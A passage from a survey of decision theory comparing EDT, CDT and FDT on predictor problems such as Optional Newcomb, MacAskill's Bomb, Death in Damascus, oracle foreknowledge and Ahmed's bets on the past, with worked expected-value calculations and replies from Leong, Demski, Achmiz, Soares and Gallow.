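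A commenter disputed Leong's claim that it is meaningless to ask what an agent would do in an impossible situation, replying that Leong had just provided a way to reason about such a situation by representing it with an impossible input. The commenter also warned against inferring from being in a situation that it must be possible. Predictors sometimes consider what you would do in situations that never arise. An agent who always makes that inference will reason wrongly in them, and her mistake may affect how the predictor treats her. This warning seems right, and it applies to a traveller who reasons that she is safe because she can see the city around her.

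Leong's definition solves the driver's problem more completely than the traveller's. The driver only has to work out what a given procedure returns, but an FDT traveller who is still choosing has to suppose that her own procedure returns something it doesn't. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes Schwarz's complaint that if such suppositions work as they do in mathematical proofs, anything would follow from them. For example, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million. The essay tentatively suggests discarding every supposition that leads to a contradiction. But then only the supposition that matches her actual choice remains, so she would need to know her choice already to apply the test.

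One could instead compare procedures, as Leong does with "always pay" and "never pay". Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar variant of FDT and decided that it does not make the reasoning easier. The driver predicts what the traveller's actual procedure will do, so the traveller would still have to imagine the driver making predictions as if that procedure behaved like another.

### Does the agent have a choice to make?

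In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong argues that, strictly speaking, someone looking at a full box has no decision to make. If the predictor is perfect, only one-boxing is consistent with what she knows, so the question of what she should do has a trivial answer. To get a real decision problem, we have to erase some of her information, such as the fact that the box is full. Two consistent stories then remain. In one, she sees a full box, takes only that box, and gets $1,000,000. In the other, she sees an empty box, takes both, and gets $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better. We also have to count what she gets whatever she sees, not just what she gets if she sees the million.

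We can easily erase too much information about how an agent decides. Suppose that an agent who takes one box will then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent who takes both will choose between nothing and $10,000,000. If we erase everything about how she decides, including her preference for more money, taking both boxes might leave her with $1,000 or $10,001,000. Leong addresses this by evaluating a policy that covers all three choices. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10,000,000.

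Demski disagreed with Leong in the comments on the essay, arguing that the agent looking at a full box does have a choice, even though she has enough information to know what she will do. CDT agents choose to take both boxes there, so they never see a full one. What an agent would do in a situation can therefore matter even if it contradicts what she knows in that situation.

Leong answered that Demski had no criterion for deciding which inconsistent acts count as options. He asked why taking both boxes is an option, if the agent can't in fact do it, when other impossible acts aren't. Demski replied that a decision procedure comes with a set of possible outputs. Someone programming a robot knows which actions it can take, even if the robot will be able to predict reliably which one it will choose. The hard part is working out what would follow from the actions it won't choose. This answer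 works well for an agent making a decision, but less well for judging agents from outside, which is Leong's purpose, since he might want to criticise an agent for never considering a good option.

They also disagreed about whether an agent can make her own situation inconsistent. Leong thinks she can do so only by analogy, because any situation she is actually in must be consistent, but her procedure can prevent her from ever being in the situation that an input represents. Demski thinks she literally makes it inconsistent. He considers the notion of an input too narrow, because an agent can learn what she will do by reasoning accurately about herself, without any input that tells her.

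This is a serious difficulty for an account based on inputs. Even if we erase the fact that the box is full, an agent who knows her own decision procedure may still deduce that she will take one box. Leong would erase some of her knowledge about herself as well. Demski objected that erasure then has so many free parameters that it hardly simplifies the original problem. A philosopher can choose by hand what to erase, using an outside view that the agent doesn't have. Leong admitted that the theory was at an early stage, but thought that a good criterion for erasure would also yield consistent counterfactuals. By the end, they mostly differed over what to study first. Leong wanted a way for an outside observer to tell whether an agent had decided well, while Demski thought the central puzzle was how the agent herself could judge.

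Leong later found a reason to doubt that erasure is always needed. *Counterfactuals as a Matter of Social Convention* compares two descriptions of a box. The first says that the box contains $1 million, and it is unclear whether this is meant to hold whatever the agent does. The second says that the box contains either nothing or $1 million, and that in this case it contains $1 million. Here the first part seems to cover every alternative, and the second part only what happened this time. A reader of the second description doesn't need to erase anything, because the wording already shows that the box could have been empty. The hitchhiker story is usually told in the second way, since we learn which travellers the driver rescues before we learn that she has rescued this one.

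### Meals she would refuse

Agents who would refute the statement fare badly in the hitchhiker story, but Demski gives an example in which they fare well. A predictor cooks dinner for an agent, serving only meals the predictor expects the agent to eat. If the predictor serves pudding, the agent can infer that she will eat it. Demski thinks the agent should still refuse meals she doesn't like, because the predictor won't serve pudding to someone who would refuse it. As with the cookie, the problem is incomplete until we know what happens if there is nothing the agent will eat. Demski suggests that the predictor could then serve nothing.

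An EDT agent who is certain that the predictor is perfect eats the pudding. She assigns probability zero to refusing, so refusing has no defined expected value to compare with that of eating. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the same certainty saved her life by making her someone who pays the driver, but here it makes her eat a pudding she dislikes. Her success with the hitchhiker problem is therefore little reason to favor EDT.

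If she has some doubt about the predictor, her choice depends on how much she dislikes pudding. If she would rather go hungry, she refuses it, and so does a CDT agent. If she would rather eat pudding than nothing, both agents eat it, and the predictor can keep serving it. An FDT agent refuses even then, provided that the predictor would otherwise cook her something better.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a costlier example called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing both her and her victim $1,000,000. Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor, and she runs the program if and only if the victim would pay. EDT and CDT agents pay, because once the program is running they would lose $1,000,000 by refusing. An FDT agent would refuse, so the blackmailer leaves the agent alone.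 But an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who is certain to target people who would pay and has more than a one in a thousand chance of targeting people who would refuse, because refusing would then have a higher expected cost than paying.

### Paying not to look

EDT agents take one box when they can't see into box B and both when they can, so they would rather not see. Isaacs and Levinstein illustrate this with a case they call Optional Newcomb. Box B is opaque, but the experimenters will reveal its contents unless the agent pays them $1. She then takes one box or two. A reliable predictor has already forecast whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take, and has put the million in box B only if the forecast was that she would take that box alone.

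An EDT agent who knows that she will keep following EDT can predict her own behaviour. If she learns what is in box B, she will take both boxes whether it is full or empty, so it is probably empty. If she doesn't learn, she will take only box B, and it is probably full. With a 99% predictor, her options are worth

letting them reveal it: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

paying not to know: 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 1 = $989,999

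She pays the dollar, and would pay anything up to $979,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to leave her worse off, since she can always ignore it. Isaacs and Levinstein think the case may be a problem for EDT, but a smaller one than their case of John, who pays to see red lights more often so that each is weaker evidence of torture. John's payment affects nothing he does later, whereas the agent in Optional Newcomb pays to stop herself from making a later choice that she already regards as a mistake. If she could commit herself to one-boxing, she would do that and keep her dollar. This is a reasonable defence of the payment, but it requires accepting that an evidentialist can object in advance to what EDT will recommend once she is better informed.

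A CDT agent doesn't pay, because the predictor has already filled box B or left it empty. She takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000. An FDT agent doesn't pay either, but she has to choose her policy more carefully than in the transparent Newcomb problem. There, the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a full box, so she can safely take both boxes if box B is empty. In Optional Newcomb, the predictor forecasts what she finally does. If her policy were to take only box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, either forecast would come true, so even a perfect predictor could leave box B empty. To rule that out, she has to take only box B even when she sees that it is empty. With a 99% predictor, she will leave with nothing about 1% of the time.

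## Bomb: a statement that the recommended choice makes nearly impossible

In Optional Newcomb, an FDT agent accepts a 1% chance of leaving with nothing because her policy earns her so much the rest of the time. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill introduced a case called Bomb, in which the loss is far less likely but far worse.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The Left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. The Right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the prediction was Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. A note from the predictor explains that the prediction was Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe,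 so she has no reputation to protect and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

The note effectively tells the agent that it will take Right, because a predictor this accurate is almost certainly correct. EDT and CDT agents take Right because they can see the bomb and prefer losing $100 to burning to death, while an FDT agent takes Left.

### What the FDT agent calculates

MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees, and one commenter on his essay pointed out that FDT's recommendation depends on this. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, which is free, so the predictor leaves the real box empty unless she makes a mistake. The real agent's response to a bomb then doesn't affect the prediction, so an FDT agent who sees one takes Right. There is a dispute only if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb and the note.

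This reading also avoids a contradiction that commenters on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) found. If the predictor always left a note correctly predicting the agent's final choice, she could not be accurate about an agent who always did the opposite of what the note predicted.

Let e be the error rate and L the dollar value that the agent puts on not burning to death. The FDT agent compares the expected costs of her function's two possible outputs on seeing the bomb:

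output "Left": e × L

output "Right": (1 − e) × 100

If the output is "Left", she dies only when the predictor wrongly expected Right. If it is "Right", she pays $100 unless the predictor wrongly expected Left, in which case she finds Left empty and takes it for free. If she values her life at $1,000,000, the expected cost of "Left" is a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar, and the expected cost of "Right" is almost exactly $100. So she takes Left, and would take Right only if she valued her life at more than about a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

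This threshold falls quickly as the predictor becomes less reliable:

| Predictor's error rate | Value of life above which FDT recommends Right |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion trillion | About $100 trillion trillion |
| 1 in a million | About $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About $1 million |
| 1 in 100 | $9,900 |

An agent who put infinite value on her life would take Right whatever the error rate. But every act carries some risk of death, so she could not use expected utility to compare any two acts.

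Another commenter suspected that the case is persuasive because of how people think about tiny risks of terrible outcomes. Many people would refuse $100 to press a button that had one chance in a trillion trillion of burning them to death, and their refusal has nothing to do with FDT. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and letting the predictor err more often. This seems a fairer test, and the theories still disagree. An FDT agent who sees the fine in the Left box still takes that box, although she could pay $100 instead.

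### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill objects that FDT breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. She doesn't need expected utility theory to work this out. He expects the reply that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of any fact about the world. He answers that she is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle about near-certainty would support his objection equally well.

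Several commenters replied that anyone who pays the driver after reaching the city also breaks Guaranteed Payoffs. Vaniver, who works at MIRI, gave an example in which an agent earns less by obeying it. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent can win two dollars or lose one. If the agent wins, the predictor pays only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs never pays after losing, because by then she is certain that paying will cost her a dollar, so she never collects when she wins. An agent who would pay makes an average of 50 cents per toss.

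MacAskill can accept this, because he distinguishes what makes an act right from the procedure a person should follow. In chess, whoever gives checkmate wins, but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. He favours a "global" version of CDT, which applies expected utility separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. Under this version, refusing to pay after losing the toss could be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who pays. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure is best to run, and so are not offering a rival to CDT and EDT, which are theories about which acts are right.

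Demski answered that these distinctions clarify the argument for FDT without refuting it. If CDT and EDT agents could choose which procedure to run in later problems, they would often choose FDT over their own theories, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. MacAskill's position is consistent, but it implies that people should acquire characters that will lead them to act wrongly. In Bomb, the best character to have had may be one that leads the agent to take Left, yet MacAskill would still say that the agent should take Right.

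### How often a Left-taker meets the bomb

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), by a LessWrong contributor who writes as Heighn, replies that an agent who would take Left almost never ends up in this situation. If a trillion trillion Left-takers and as many Right-takers faced the predictor, we should expect one Left-taker to die and the others to pay nothing, while the Right-takers would pay about a hundred trillion trillion dollars in total. Heighn quotes Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's objection to calling airline passengers morons because their plane crashed.

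Demski makes the same point about a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite process for putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across everything that process can produce. If MacAskill had described only a bomb in one box and a fee for the other, FDT would have recommended Right. By adding a predictor who might have left the box empty, he made the outcomes without a bomb part of the problem.

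MacAskill doubts that we should judge a choice by the probabilities the agent had before she learned her situation. Suppose she used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but found after tasting both that she prefers hummus. Judging by her earlier probabilities seems to favour avocado. Demski replies that they favour a policy of choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to like. This policy agrees with ordinary updating because the sandwiches on offer don't depend on a prediction of how she will respond to the taste. In Bomb, the predictor fills the box according to how the agent would respond to seeing it, so judging by the earlier probabilities gives a different answer from updating.

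In the comments on Heighn's essay, Said Achmiz argued that none of this helps someone who is looking at a bomb. Achmiz would accept Left as an excellent gamble if the boxes were closed, but they are open, and the question is what to do in this scene, however rare it is. Achmiz suggested taking Left unless it contains a bomb. Because the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a bomb, agents who follow this policy will almost always find one and pay the $100. A person could reasonably think that a fair price, but the policy is worse by the expected costs above.

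Heighn would take Right when faced with the bomb, reasoning that a bomb means the simulation has already chosen Right, and that the real agent must match it just as two calculators must agree on a sum. Heighn still held that Left is the correct decision, since the agent's procedure makes the choice inside the simulation before there is any bomb. Achmiz couldn't see what they still disagreed about. The complaint was fair, because the predictor can err, so an agent can see the bomb and take Left, and FDT tells her to.

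Other defenders of Left said that by taking it, the agent ensures that there never was a bomb. Achmiz asked what would happen if a perfect predictor correctly foresaw Right, but a cosmic ray then struck the agent's brain and made her grab Left. Presumably the bomb would go off. The defenders' claim must therefore be about the output of her decision function, which determines the prediction and is unchanged by the ray, rather than about the movement of her hand.

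Another commenter on Heighn's essay thought the two sides were reading different problem statements. Most readers take it as given that the scene is happening. A defender of FDT treats the scene as an input to the agent's procedure and asks what the procedure should return, knowing that the answer partly determines whether anyone ever receives that input. Achmiz thought it incoherent to say that something happening to an agent might be impossible. The disagreement is therefore about whether possibilities the agent has ruled out by looking should still count in her decision.

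Someone else tried to persuade Achmiz with a case in which the agent chooses before she knows how things will turn out. A lender will help her only if she is the sort of person who would repay him even in an extremely unlikely situation where repaying would cost her life. Achmiz denied that being that sort of person would benefit her, even before the loan. Yet Achmiz was willing to let the lender implant a device that would kill her if she didn't repay, although she would then die either way in the unlikely situation. Achmiz's denial goes further than MacAskill, whose global CDT could recommend being the sort of person the lender wants. Critics who agree about the bomb can therefore disagree about what sort of person it is good to be.

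The 2025 essay defends Left differently, by denying that the agent knows she will burn. The predictor's simulation of her sees what she sees, so she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking Left hurts nobody and saves the real agent $100. A commenter replied by imagining a predictor who analyses the agent's brain without simulating it. FDT still recommends Left in that case, but the agent no longer has any particular reason to think she might be a simulation.

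The argument also does little to favour FDT over EDT. As with the transparent boxes, an evidentialist who is also unsure whether she is real or simulated, and who cares about the real agent, agrees with FDT and takes Left. If she cares only about herself, she takes Right, because Left kills her if she is real, and her choice doesn't matter to her if she is about to vanish with the simulation.

### Deciding case by case

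Soares argues more generally that a small chance of error shouldn't make much difference to how an agent reasons. He told Carlsmith he had a theorem that anyone who disagrees with FDT must disagree with it in cases where the predictor is perfect. The theorem is unpublished, and Soares said he had written down what looked to him like a proof but had not had a computer check it.

Soares proposes splitting a problem into the case where the predictor reasoned correctly and the case where she didn't, calculating the value of each act in each case, and weighting those values by the probability of each case. He thinks everyone agrees on how to combine the cases, and that everyone would avoid the bomb if the predictor had only guessed, so any dispute must be about the case where she reasoned correctly. In that case, an agent who would take Left never sees a bomb, so when someone asks Soares to assume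 that he sees one, he replies that he almost certainly doesn't.

To show that the best choice overall can be a poor one in the case that actually obtains, he describes three games, one of which a die has selected:

| Game | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowball | $5 | $4 | $0 |
| Highball | $0 | $4 | $5 |
| Extremeball | $5 | $4 | $5 |

Middle is not the best choice in any of the games, but if the player doesn't know which game she is in, its expected value is $4, compared with about $3.33 for each of the other choices. If she chooses Middle and the game turns out to be extremeball, it would be unfair to call her a fool. Achmiz could accept all of this, since the player hasn't seen the die, whereas the agent in Bomb has seen the box.

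Carlsmith noted that "correct" did not quite describe Soares's good case, because a coin toss can also be correct by luck. Soares agreed and proposed treating a fallible predictor as one who, say, reasons correctly 95% of the time and tosses a coin the other 5%, which makes her right 97.5% of the time. They also agreed that this substitution is not valid in every problem. It works when only the accuracy of the forecast matters to the agent, not how the predictor arrived at it.

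We can apply this to the version of Bomb with the $1,000 fine. If the predictor reasons correctly, a Left-taker finds no fine and pays nothing, while a Right-taker pays $100. If she tosses a coin, the fine is in the box half the time, so the expected costs are $500 and $50. Combining the cases gives

output "Left": 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 500 = $25

output "Right": 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 = $97.50

The FDT agent takes Left. An evidentialist choosing a policy before she looks would get the same figures, because her policy gives her no evidence about whether the predictor tossed a coin.

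But an EDT agent who has already seen the fine can't use those weights. The fine shows that the predictor forecast Right, so if the agent takes Left, the forecast was wrong. A predictor who reasons correctly is never wrong, so taking Left would prove that the predictor had tossed a coin.

| What the agent supposes | Chance of a coin toss, before she looks | Chance of a coin toss, once she has seen the fine |
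|---|---|---|
| She responds to the fine by taking Left | 5% | 100% |
| She responds to the fine by taking Right | 5% | 2.6% |

The 2.6% is 0.025 / 0.975, the share of correct forecasts that came from lucky tosses. When the EDT agent evaluates Left, she gives no weight to the case where the predictor reasoned correctly, so she never has to decide what would happen in it. She takes Right because it costs her $100, while Left costs $1,000.

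Carlsmith uses the same form of argument to conclude that the traveller should not pay, since by not paying she shows that it was safe not to. Soares replies that she is treating the driver's accuracy as something she controls. That would be a good answer to someone who claimed such control, but an evidentialist claims only that her act would be evidence. Here the evidence is sound, since everyone who sees the fine and takes Left has met a predictor who tossed a coin. Soares's reply assumes that such evidence shouldn't affect the choice, which is the point in dispute.

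Splitting the cases works better as an argument against CDT. A CDT agent's choice doesn't cause the predictor to reason or to toss a coin, so she gives the two cases the same weights whichever act she considers. But even where the predictor reasoned correctly, she imagines taking Left with the fine still inside. She and the FDT agent therefore disagree about a perfect predictor, as Soares's theorem implies.

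Soares also gave Carlsmith a new version of the cookie and the bonk. A coin lands "bonk" 99.9999% of the time and "cookie" 0.0001% of the time, and the problem states that the agent's choice matches the coin. Nothing connects the coin to how the agent decides. She could do the opposite however it landed, and the problem doesn't specify what would happen then. Soares concludes that adding a little uncertainty to a problem doesn't complete it.

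This example does count against EDT. Given that the agent takes the cookie, the coin must have landed "cookie", so an EDT agent sees nothing wrong with taking it. She would take it however the coin landed, and the statement would be false of her 999,999 times in a million. If the coin had been certain to land "bonk", she would have taken the bonk, as in the original problem. Soares thinks a theory's advice should never change so sharply when a certainty becomes a near-certainty.

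He is right that EDT does this with the coin, as it does with the hitchhiker's driver, but it doesn't do so in Bomb. An EDT agent who is certain that the predictor is perfect concludes that she will take Right and never considers Left. If she has some doubt, she considers Left, sees that it would kill her, and still takes Right. The coin example also differs from the version with the fine because it leads the agent to believe falsely that her choice will match the coin. In the version with the fine, she correctly believes that taking Left would reveal a guess.

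### Keeping a commitment

A proposal from 2026 keeps FDT's verdict about the bomb but drops the claim that taking Left is rational. It starts from the common view that binding yourself in advance is sometimes beneficial, and suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to. Decision theory would still determine which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would cover how people should bind their future selves to irrational ones.

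On this account, an agent who sees the bomb thinks Right is the better choice and wants to take it. She then asks what she would have committed to before the prediction. A policy of taking Left would almost certainly have saved her $100, at a risk too small to worry about, so she takes Left out of loyalty to her earlier self. She doesn't have to believe that she is changing the past or that the bomb may not be there. The account's author thinks it makes the choice easier to understand, but considers the usual way of thinking about FDT closer to the truth.

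This proposal resembles MacAskill's global CDT, since both allow that a good disposition can produce an irrational act, but it also covers situations the agent never thought about when she made her commitment. It must explain why she would make such a broad commitment, and the explanation depends on her decision theory. A CDT agent benefits only if she commits before the predictor studies her. The author replies that hardly anyone has studied real people closely enough for this to matter. But the predictor in Bomb is long dead, and if the predictor ran her simulation before the agent committed, a CDT agent has no reason to extend the commitment to this case.

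Before she looks in the box, an EDT agent has a reason to commit to taking Left, because the commitment is excellent evidence that the box is empty. She loses that reason once she sees the bomb. In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, two commenters otherwise sympathetic to FDT's approach agreed that a selfish agent who had failed to commit beforehand would be rational to take Right. The 2026 proposal leaves open the empirical question of whether a person could keep the commitment with her life at stake. If she would abandon it on seeing a bomb, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen that and put one in the box.

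## Foreknowledge and deterministic laws: being told what one will do

The predictor's note in Bomb tells the agent that she will almost certainly take Right. The calculations so far have assumed that she can believe a prediction like this, give each option a probability and still choose, but some philosophers deny that anyone can do this.

### Can a deliberating agent predict her own choice?

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that while an agent is deliberating, she has no credences (degrees of belief) about the acts she is choosing between. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Their main argument is that bets can't measure such credences. We can usually measure how strongly someone believes something by the odds at which she will bet on it. A person who is 50% sure of rain, for example, will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. But if the agent with the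 cookie and the bonk is offered a ticket worth $1 if she takes the cookie, she will buy it at any price below a dollar, because she can make it pay. Her price therefore shows what she wants, not how likely she thought she was to take the cookie. They add that such a credence would be useless to her, because she can work out whether an act is worth choosing without knowing how likely she is to choose it.

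Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in 2002 and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. In the same year James Joyce replied that Levi relies on a faulty account of how to measure belief. That seems right, because if offering a bet changes what the agent will do, the bet may fail to measure a belief she still has. Joyce agrees that an agent's beliefs about what she will do don't help to justify the act, but he thinks they help to cause it. When she decides on something, she comes to believe that she will do it, and this belief is self-fulfilling. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects outright the thesis that deliberation excludes self-prediction.

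The thesis is also hard to confine to acts. A homeowner who holds the letter from the perfect predictor knows that she has termites if and only if she will refuse to pay, so her credence that she has termites must equal her credence that she will refuse. Spohn and Levi would have to say that she can't have a credence about termites either, even though whether she has them is an ordinary fact about her house.

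If they are right, an EDT agent can't calculate conditional probabilities by dividing by the probability of her act, because her act has no probability. She would have to take the conditional probabilities as basic. She could still believe that box B is 99% likely to be full given that she one-boxes, without any view on how likely she is to one-box. She would also be safe from the bonk, since the announcement could not give the cookie a probability of zero while she was deliberating. But she would lose the benefit of certainty in Parfit's hitchhiker. If she took it as settled that she was in the city, she would keep the money even if she knew the driver was a perfect predictor.

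If the critics are right, the usual fraction works whenever every act has a nonzero probability, but an announcement can still trap her by reducing an act's probability to zero. Joyce's account suggests that she could escape by deciding to take the cookie and thereby coming to believe that she will. The EDT formula gives her no reason to do this, because the cookie's value is undefined until she thinks she might take it.

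### Death in Damascus

CDT agents never divide by the probability of an act, but CDT's advice can still depend on it. Gallow shows this in *Decision and foreknowledge* with Death in Damascus, where Death has predicted which city the agent will be in and is waiting there. Suppose that both cities are equally easy to reach and that survival is worth 1. Because Death's location doesn't depend causally on her choice, the value of going to Aleppo equals her credence that she will be in Damascus, and the value of going to Damascus equals her credence that she will be in Aleppo. The surer she becomes that she will go to one city, the more strongly CDT recommends the other, and Gallow says that CDT here "forbids your prediction".

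As before, the trip to Aleppo costs $1,000 and survival is worth $1,000,000. If she is 49.95% sure that she will go to Aleppo, CDT values both options at $499,500, even though she is certain that Death will be wherever she goes.

The anonymous commenter in the MIRI exchange suspected that problems with perfect predictors are often inconsistent, and this case seems to support this. The agent can't simultaneously believe the prediction is perfect, know what she will do and follow CDT, because CDT recommends whichever city she knows she won't visit. One might conclude that a CDT agent can never face this problem and that her death in it is no objection to CDT.

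Soares answers that this depends on which counterfactuals we use to define a best response. For an agent who expects to stay in Damascus, leaving is the best response only if she supposes that Death would still be there if she left. An FDT agent supposes that he would be in Aleppo instead. Staying then saves her $1,000, so she can believe the prediction, know that she will stay, and follow her theory without contradiction. An EDT agent can do the same, because choosing either city is evidence that Death is there.

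The contradiction therefore comes from combining the story with CDT's way of supposing. It doesn't save the CDT agent, because if she has to be in one of the cities at noon, Death will be there too. She may have stopped deliberating at 49.95%, where CDT permits either choice, or run out of time while CDT still favoured the other city.

Gallow counts this instability as a flaw in CDT but thinks there is something right in the advice. Whichever city the agent is travelling to, she should believe that going to the other would save her life. A friend who could see Death waiting in Aleppo would want her to go to Damascus. On this view, it is a "fatalistic illusion" to say that her choice doesn't matter because she will die anyway, since she can control whether she dies even though she can't control whether she expects to. Soares would reply that the friend is imagining a perfect predictor who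 has made a mistake.

### A machine that defeats every announcement

A forecast is harder to get right if the person it concerns hears it first. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a machine with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light it will turn on, it turns on the other. Such a machine would be easy to build. Someone who knew the laws of a deterministic universe and its complete state at some past moment, and who could do any calculation, ought to be able to predict which light comes on. But her prediction will be wrong if anyone enters it into a working machine.

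She could still predict correctly if nobody entered the prediction, or if she stood outside the universe, where her prediction could not affect the machine. Someone who writes a decision problem is outside it in the same way until they stipulate that the agent knows what the problem says. After that, the statement of what the agent will choose can be true only if the agent still makes that choice after learning of it. The table shows this for several listeners who are certain of what they hear.

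| Who or what receives the announcement | One announcement and the response | The other announcement and the response | Which can be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorst's machine | "Red": turns on green | "Green": turns on red | Neither |
| CDT agent, when Death names the city where they will meet | "Damascus": goes to Aleppo | "Aleppo": stays in Damascus | Neither |
| CDT or FDT agent with the cookie and the bonk | "Bonk": takes the cookie | "Cookie": takes the cookie | Only "cookie" |
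| EDT agent with the cookie and the bonk | "Bonk": takes the bonk | "Cookie": takes the cookie | Either |

So a problem can coherently tell some agents what they will choose, but not others.

Dorst draws a conclusion about physics rather than choice. Everyone agrees that a working machine can't receive a correct prediction, but this doesn't explain why the predictor must fail. If laws of nature already exist and drive events forward, it is mysterious why a machine in her future should prevent her from knowing them, or even guessing them correctly. Dorst therefore favours Humeanism, the view that laws only summarise everything that ever happens, including the prediction and the machine's response. If the predictor has the past state right and calculates correctly, the machine's response shows that her summary was wrong.

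The philosopher Jenann Ismael has proposed a different explanation, that nobody inside a universe can know that she has found every force acting in it. Dorst answers that she could still correctly guess that she had. But the Humean explanation has a problem too, because it works only if there are not yet any facts about the future, and that view of time is hard to reconcile with relativity. Dorst also grants that one could accept the impossibility without explaining it. Accepting it is enough for decision theory, because the table doesn't depend on what laws are.

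### News from the future

The announcements so far could have come from a forecaster who studied the agent beforehand. Gallow considers a different source, an "oracle" (perhaps a time traveller) who reports the future as other people report the past. Gallow defines an agent as having foreknowledge when she knows something about the future and the future events themselves caused her belief.

Suppose an agent can take $1 or $100, and the oracle tells her that she will take the $1. Gallow says she should take the $100, because the news changes neither what she wants nor what she would get from each option. Someone who knows he will sleep through an important meeting can't excuse himself by saying that he will miss it anyway, because he knows this only on the assumption that he stays in bed. Likewise, the agent could decide to take the $100 and, as she reached for it, become confident that the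 oracle was wrong or that she had misremembered what it said.

On this account, an oracle can truthfully tell someone that she will take the $1 if she is going to choose badly. The oracle can know her choice even though the choice isn't inevitable. This resembles Soares's treatment of the cookie and the bonk, but Gallow accepts the listed $100 as given, while Soares would first ask what happens to people who would prove the oracle wrong.

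Gallow thinks an agent should use some foreknowledge. Suppose someone offers her a bet on a fair coin that costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, and the oracle says the coin will land tails. If she used the coin's 50% chance of heads, she would value the bet at $25 and accept a bet she was sure to lose. Her choice doesn't affect the coin, so she should hold tails fixed and refuse.

The oracle can also tell the agent how her choice will match a fact she can't affect. In a case that Gallow adapts from the philosopher John Roberts, Santa has left two presents, one for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. The agent can put a sticker on either present, and the oracle says that the one she puts it on contains the toy. An EDT agent who values the toy at $100 would pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present, since that would prove that she got the toy.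 Gallow objects that the sticker doesn't change what Santa left, and that a bystander who looked inside either present would know she was wasting $90.

This is XOR blackmail without the greedy predictor. The oracle's statement is honest, and her choice affects when the oracle can truthfully make it, but not where the toy is. By the FDT agent's reasoning about termites, she should keep her $90. Under Christopher Hitchcock's version of causal decision theory, she should pay, because she should intervene on her act before taking the oracle's news into account.

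Other cases show that CDT agents have self-fulfilling beliefs too. A pauper is about to go into battle. She has a 90% chance of surviving if she spends her savings on armour and a 10% chance if she doesn't. The oracle tells her that she will survive. Let her life be worth 10 and her savings 1, and let c be her credence that she will buy the armour. Gallow calculates the CDT values as

buying: 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c

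not buying: 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c

If she buys it, she should think it probably saved her, because going without would have been worth only 2. If she doesn't, she should think she never needed it. CDT therefore recommends buying if c is above 20% and not buying if it is below, so an agent who starts out fairly sure of either choice will go on to make it.

An EDT agent doesn't buy the armour, since she expects to survive either way and 11 is more than 10. As with the hitchhiker, her policy makes a favourable prediction rare, because an honest oracle can predict survival for at most about one in ten of the people who would then go without armour.

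The philosopher Reuben Stern proposes that an agent should hold the oracle's news fixed while imagining taking each option. Gallow points out that an agent choosing between $1 and $100 could then find the two options equally good. If the oracle says only that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes, she has to imagine being $100 richer even if she takes the $1.

### Betting on the past and on the laws

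If the laws of nature are deterministic, the agent's choice follows from the past whether or not an oracle reports it. Arif Ahmed has used this to construct bets on which EDT seems to give the right advice and CDT the wrong advice. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives the payoffs for a bet on the past. The agent is certain of determinism and can raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, entails that she keeps it down.

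| Choice | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

P is true exactly when she keeps her arm down, so nobody can ever win the $10 or lose the $10. The EDT agent expects to lose $1 by raising her arm and win $1 by keeping it down, and she keeps it down. The CDT agent can't affect yesterday or the laws, so she gives P some fixed probability p:

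raising her arm: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

keeping it down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

She raises her arm, because that looks better by $9 whatever p is, and she always loses $1.

In the bet on the laws, a scientist is almost sure, say 99%, that a deterministic law, L, is true. She can assert L or deny it, and cares only about saying something true. If her choice is no evidence about L, asserting it has an expected value of 0.99 under EDT, and denying it has 0.01. CDT can favour denial, given a common account of what would have happened if she had acted differently: the past would have been the same until shortly before her act, when a tiny "miracle" would have broken the laws.

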